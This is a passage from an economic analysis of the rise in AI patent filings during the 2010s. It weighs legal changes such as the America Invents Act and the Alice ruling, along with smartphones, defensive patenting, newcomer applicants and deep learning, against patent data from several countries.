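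The 1984 break in patenting was clearest among American inventors. There was a break in electrical and mechanical patents that year, but no significant break in chemical or drug patents. Hall then sorted the patents of publicly traded companies by the owner's industry instead of by technology. Nearly all the growth came from electrical, computing and instrument companies, which had begun to patent more in every technology.

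Hall concluded that these companies had changed their strategy. The new court had made patents easier to enforce, and two legal campaigns showed how expensive infringement could be. Texas Instruments won royalties from its competitors in 1985 and 1986, and Polaroid forced Kodak out of instant cameras, which cost Kodak almost a billion dollars. Of these developments, only the court came early enough to cause a break in 1984.

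Hall's result shows a gap in Kortum and Lerner's method. If a legal change mostly affects the companies with the most to lose in court, foreigners may not respond to it much. To find the cause of a surge, we need to know who filed the patents, as well as where and in which classes.

### What each cause predicts for AI

The same reasoning gives different predictions for the possible causes of the AI boom:

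- If companies were patenting more of everything, AI's share of all patents should stay the same.
- A change in US law should affect filings at the US office, including those by foreigners, in every technology the law covers. Filings in Japan should hardly change.
- A better AI technique should raise filings in many countries, but mainly in the classes where it works well.
- Smartphones or cloud computing should also have an effect in many countries, strongest in communications and networks.
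- If companies were stockpiling patents for protection, large companies with many competitors should account for most of the growth, and the number of patents per company should rise.

### Patenting of every kind

Growth in overall patenting explains little of the long-run increase in AI patents. AI applications at the US patent office rose from 30,000 in 2002 to more than 60,000 in 2018, and their share of all applications rose from 9% to nearly 16%, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Releases Benchmark Study on the Artificial Intelligence Patent Landscape* (2020). Those figures imply that total applications grew by only about an eighth. If AI's share had stayed at 9%, there would have been about 34,000 AI applications in 2018.

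A general boom in software doesn't explain much more of the rise. Webb, Short and colleagues (2018), in *Some Facts of High-Tech Patenting*, found that software applications at the US office grew by 169% between 2000 and 2013, compared with 123% for all applications. The change in US publication rules in late 2000 inflates both figures, but their ratio implies that software outgrew patenting overall by only about 1.5% a year.

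Patenting fell in the recession of 2009 and then recovered, which could make AI patenting appear to accelerate in 2010. We can check this by comparing AI patents with the same applicants' other patents, using yearly counts from Damioli and colleagues. The table gives average annual growth.

| Years | AI families | Other families | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2009 | 11% | −1% | 12 |
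| 2010–2014 | 16% | 3% | 13 |
| 2015 | 41% | 4% | 37 |

AI growth rose by more than five percentage points after 2009, but growth in the applicants' other patents rose by about four. Most of the early acceleration in this series could therefore be a recovery that affected all patenting. In the earlier comparison, AI's lead widened after 2010, but almost all of that widening came from 2015. The calculation assumes that the recession hit AI filings as hard as other filings. It may not have, because many AI applicants were young companies that were growing anyway.

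Some companies may also have filed their first AI patent because they were expanding in general. Damioli and colleagues looked at 10,624 applicants who entered AI between 2003 and 2013. On average, these applicants filed 24 other patent families in the three years before their first AI patent and 44 in the three years after it. Damioli and colleagues suggest that AI helped the applicants invent other things, but a company that had just enlarged its research budget would show the same pattern.

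### American law

The America Invents Act became law in September 2011. Under the old rules, an inventor who could prove they had invented something first could win a US patent over someone who had filed first. For applications with an effective filing date of 16 March 2013 or later, priority normally goes to the first inventor to file (Brookings, *The United States Transitions to a 'First-Inventor-To-File' Patent System*). *The Leahy-Smith America Invents Act* (Lerner, Speen and Leamon, 2015) calls the act possibly the largest change in US patent policy in over half a century.

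Applicants rushed to file under the old rules. The blog eric190g (2013), relaying counts from the patent-law site Patently-O, reports about 60,000 full applications in March 2013, compared with about 20,000 in January. The spike is large in monthly data but affects annual counts much less, because many of those applications would otherwise have been filed later the same year.

The new rule also gave inventors a lasting reason to file sooner. If everyone began to file two months earlier, the year of the change would contain 14 months' worth of inventions, and the next year 12 again. The act could therefore produce a temporary bump, but not years of faster growth. AI families in the Damioli series grew by only 9% in 2013, less than in any of the three years before. The act also covered every technology, so it doesn't explain why AI patenting would grow faster than patenting in other fields.

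Two US Supreme Court rulings should have slowed AI patenting. In *Bilski* (2010) the Court rejected a patent on a business method because it claimed an abstract idea. In *Alice* (June 2014) it extended this reasoning to software, ruling that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer isn't enough for a patent. Many AI inventions are mathematical methods that run on computers, so they were at risk of being refused patents.

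*Adjusting to Alice* (Toole and Pairolero, 2020), a study for the US patent office, measured the effect by comparing 33 technology classes that had been involved in court cases over abstract ideas with 382 that hadn't. In the 18 months after *Alice*, the first review of an application in the affected classes became 31% more likely to end in a rejection for ineligible subject matter. The outcome also depended more on which examiner handled the case, as the variation between examiners rose by 26%.

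In January 2019 the US patent office told examiners to accept a claim that puts an abstract idea to a practical use. Within a year, examiners had become 25% less likely to reject claims as abstract ideas, and the variation between examiners had fallen by 44%. The guidance may have encouraged AI filings from 2019 onwards, but it came too late to have caused a rise in the early 2010s.

Toole and Pairolero used only applications filed before each change, because applicants could have reworded later ones in response. Their results therefore measure how examiners behaved, not how many applicants *Alice* deterred from filing. The law firm Foley & Lardner says in *Adjusting to Alice* that many technology companies hesitated to file. Even so, software-related patents made up 63% of US grants in 2021, according to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Patent Grants Fell 7% Last Year* (2022).

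The two rulings came in 2010 and 2014, close to the two most likely dates for a break in AI patenting. Both made AI patents harder to get in the United States, yet filings grew faster at both dates, so whatever caused the rise outweighed the rulings. David, de Souza and Schommer found that US applications with AI terms in their titles began a tenfold rise in 2015, within a year of *Alice*.

Kortum and Lerner's comparison of domestic and foreign applicants also counts against a legal cause. A legal change that made US patents more attractive should have drawn in foreigners as well, but Webb and colleagues found that machine-learning applications at the US office had grown exponentially since 2010 and that American inventors filed most of them.

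### Smartphones, cloud computing and sensors

Other digital technologies fit the early dates better than deep learning does. Smartphones and cloud computing spread quickly around 2010, and cameras and other sensors became cheap. These technologies could have raised AI patenting by supplying data and computing power, or by creating products that needed AI, such as voice assistants and drones.

Support for this explanation is mixed across technology classes. AI patenting accelerated in image recognition and self-driving, where cheap cameras matter. But it slowed in telephony, and AI filings for personal devices grew only about as fast as patents in general between 2013 and 2016. If smartphones had been the main cause, these two fields should have been among the leaders. Drone patents rose sharply in the 2010s, but Webb and colleagues found no more than several hundred US applications a year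 up to 2015, too few to have much effect on an AI total of many thousands.

Japan is also hard to explain by smartphones and cloud computing. It had both, but AI patent applications there fell slightly in 2011 and 2012 and only began to grow in 2014. Japanese companies may have been slow to exploit the new technologies, but a cause that operated worldwide in 2010 should have had some effect on applications in one of the largest patent systems.

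Some of the overlap comes from definitions. Guidetti and colleagues count a robot patent as AI-enhanced if it mentions the cloud. Words about data and connectivity were the second most common group of AI terms they found in robot patents, after words about learning and intelligence.

### Patents as protection

A phone or a chip can contain technology covered by thousands of patents held by hundreds of owners. Its manufacturer can hardly avoid infringing some of them, so it collects its own patents to trade for licences or to use in a countersuit. According to Hall, this helped double the number of patents per dollar of research in semiconductors within about ten years.

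Smartphone makers had good reason to do the same around 2011. Webb and colleagues count at least 50 lawsuits between Apple and Samsung and 20 between Apple and Google. In 2011 a group including Apple, Microsoft and Sony paid $4.5 billion for the patents of Nortel, a bankrupt maker of telecommunications equipment.

But AI patenting didn't grow as we would expect if companies were stockpiling patents. The average AI applicant filed fewer AI patent families over time, and the 50 largest applicants lost much of their share. The ranking of applicants also changed a lot from year to year. Damioli and colleagues ranked applicants by their number of AI families and correlated each year's ranking with the previous year's (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlation fell from about 0.3 in 2000 to less than 0.1 in 2016, while the correlation for the same applicants' other patents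 stayed near 0.85. If established companies were racing to build the largest collection, the AI ranking should have been much more stable.

Stockpiling may have mattered more in the United States, whose companies are underrepresented in those data. Microsoft, IBM and Google filed the most US machine-learning patents between 2000 and 2015, and all three own large patent collections.

### Where did the newcomers come from?

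The share of AI applicants who were filing their first AI patent rose from just over 55% in 2006 to almost 70% in the mid-2010s. Combined with the total number of applicants, these shares imply that the number of newcomers rose from about 670 in 2006 to 3,900 in 2016, while the number of returning applicants rose from about 550 to 1,700. Newcomers therefore account for most of the increase, but the number of returning applicants also tripled.

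A rising share of newcomers is partly a result of fast growth, not a cause of it. Suppose half of each year's applicants file again the next year, and all other applicants are new. If the number of applicants grows by 10% a year, newcomers make up about 55% of them (1 − 0.5 ÷ 1.1). If it grows by 40%, their share is about 64%, even though half of applicants still return the next year.

Newcomers also gained share in the surge that Kortum and Lerner studied, which covered most technologies, so the arrival of newcomers in AI doesn't by itself point to a breakthrough there. Their characteristics are more informative. Their average age at their first AI patent fell from 19 years in 2006 to 12 in 2016, and their median number of employees fell from about 150 to about 80. Most of those who entered between 2003 and 2013 were not experienced patentees moving into AI, since roughly three quarters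 had filed few or no other patents in the three years before.

Easier filing is the weakest explanation. Cheaper or simpler applications would bring newcomers into every technology, so AI would not pull ahead. Support aimed specifically at AI, such as China's technology plans, could have had that effect, but those plans date from 2015 at the earliest.

Fashion is harder to rule out as a cause of the rise. Webb and colleagues found a burst of neural-network patents in the 1990s, with Japanese companies playing a large part. US filings passed that peak only recently. Neural networks worked too poorly for most uses in the 1990s, so companies can evidently file many patents on a technique because they expect it to succeed. Start-ups also have a motive to file because a patent can help them raise money. Hall found that, in industries whose products combine many patents, investors after 1984 valued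 new companies' patents more highly than those of established companies.

New technical opportunity explains why the newcomers were young, specialised and spread over many industries, and fashion may have added to their number. Both would follow a visible success like AlexNet, so the 44% jump in applicants in 2015 is consistent with either explanation. Checking how many of the 2015 newcomers filed again or paid to keep their patents in force could separate the two. Companies that had found something useful should have been more likely to do either than companies that had followed a trend.

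### The causes compared

The table compares each possible cause with three observations. AI patenting sped up moderately in 2010–2012 and more sharply around 2015. The acceleration was strongest in images, robots and vehicles. It came mostly from outside China at first, reached Japan in 2014, and then became largely Chinese.

| Cause | Timing | Spread over classes | Spread over countries |
|---|---|---|---|
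| Growth in all patenting | Fits 2010–2012, not 2015 | Poor: AI outgrew other patents | Poor: total filings fell in Japan as AI filings rose |
| America Invents Act | Poor: no AI spike in 2013 | Poor: covered every technology | Poor: United States only |
| *Alice* ruling | Should have slowed filings from 2014 | Should have slowed software | United States only |
| Smartphones, cloud and sensors | Fits 2010–2012 | Mixed: images fit, telephony doesn't | Mixed: Japan started late |
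| Defensive patenting | Fits 2011–2012 | Mixed: should be strongest in phones and electronics | Possible in the United States, unlikely for Chinese universities |
| Chinese subsidies and plans | Subsidies too early, plans fit 2015 onwards | Subsidies covered every class, plans favoured AI and robots | Poor: China only |
| New words and codes | Words fit 2013 onwards, codes could fit any date | Depends on the search method | Could affect any country |
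| Large datasets | Fits 2010 onwards | Mixed: images fit, speech doesn't | Mixed: Japan started late |
| Deep learning | Too late for 2010–2012, fits 2015 | Mixed: images fit, speech doesn't | Good: fits Japan's rise from 2014 |
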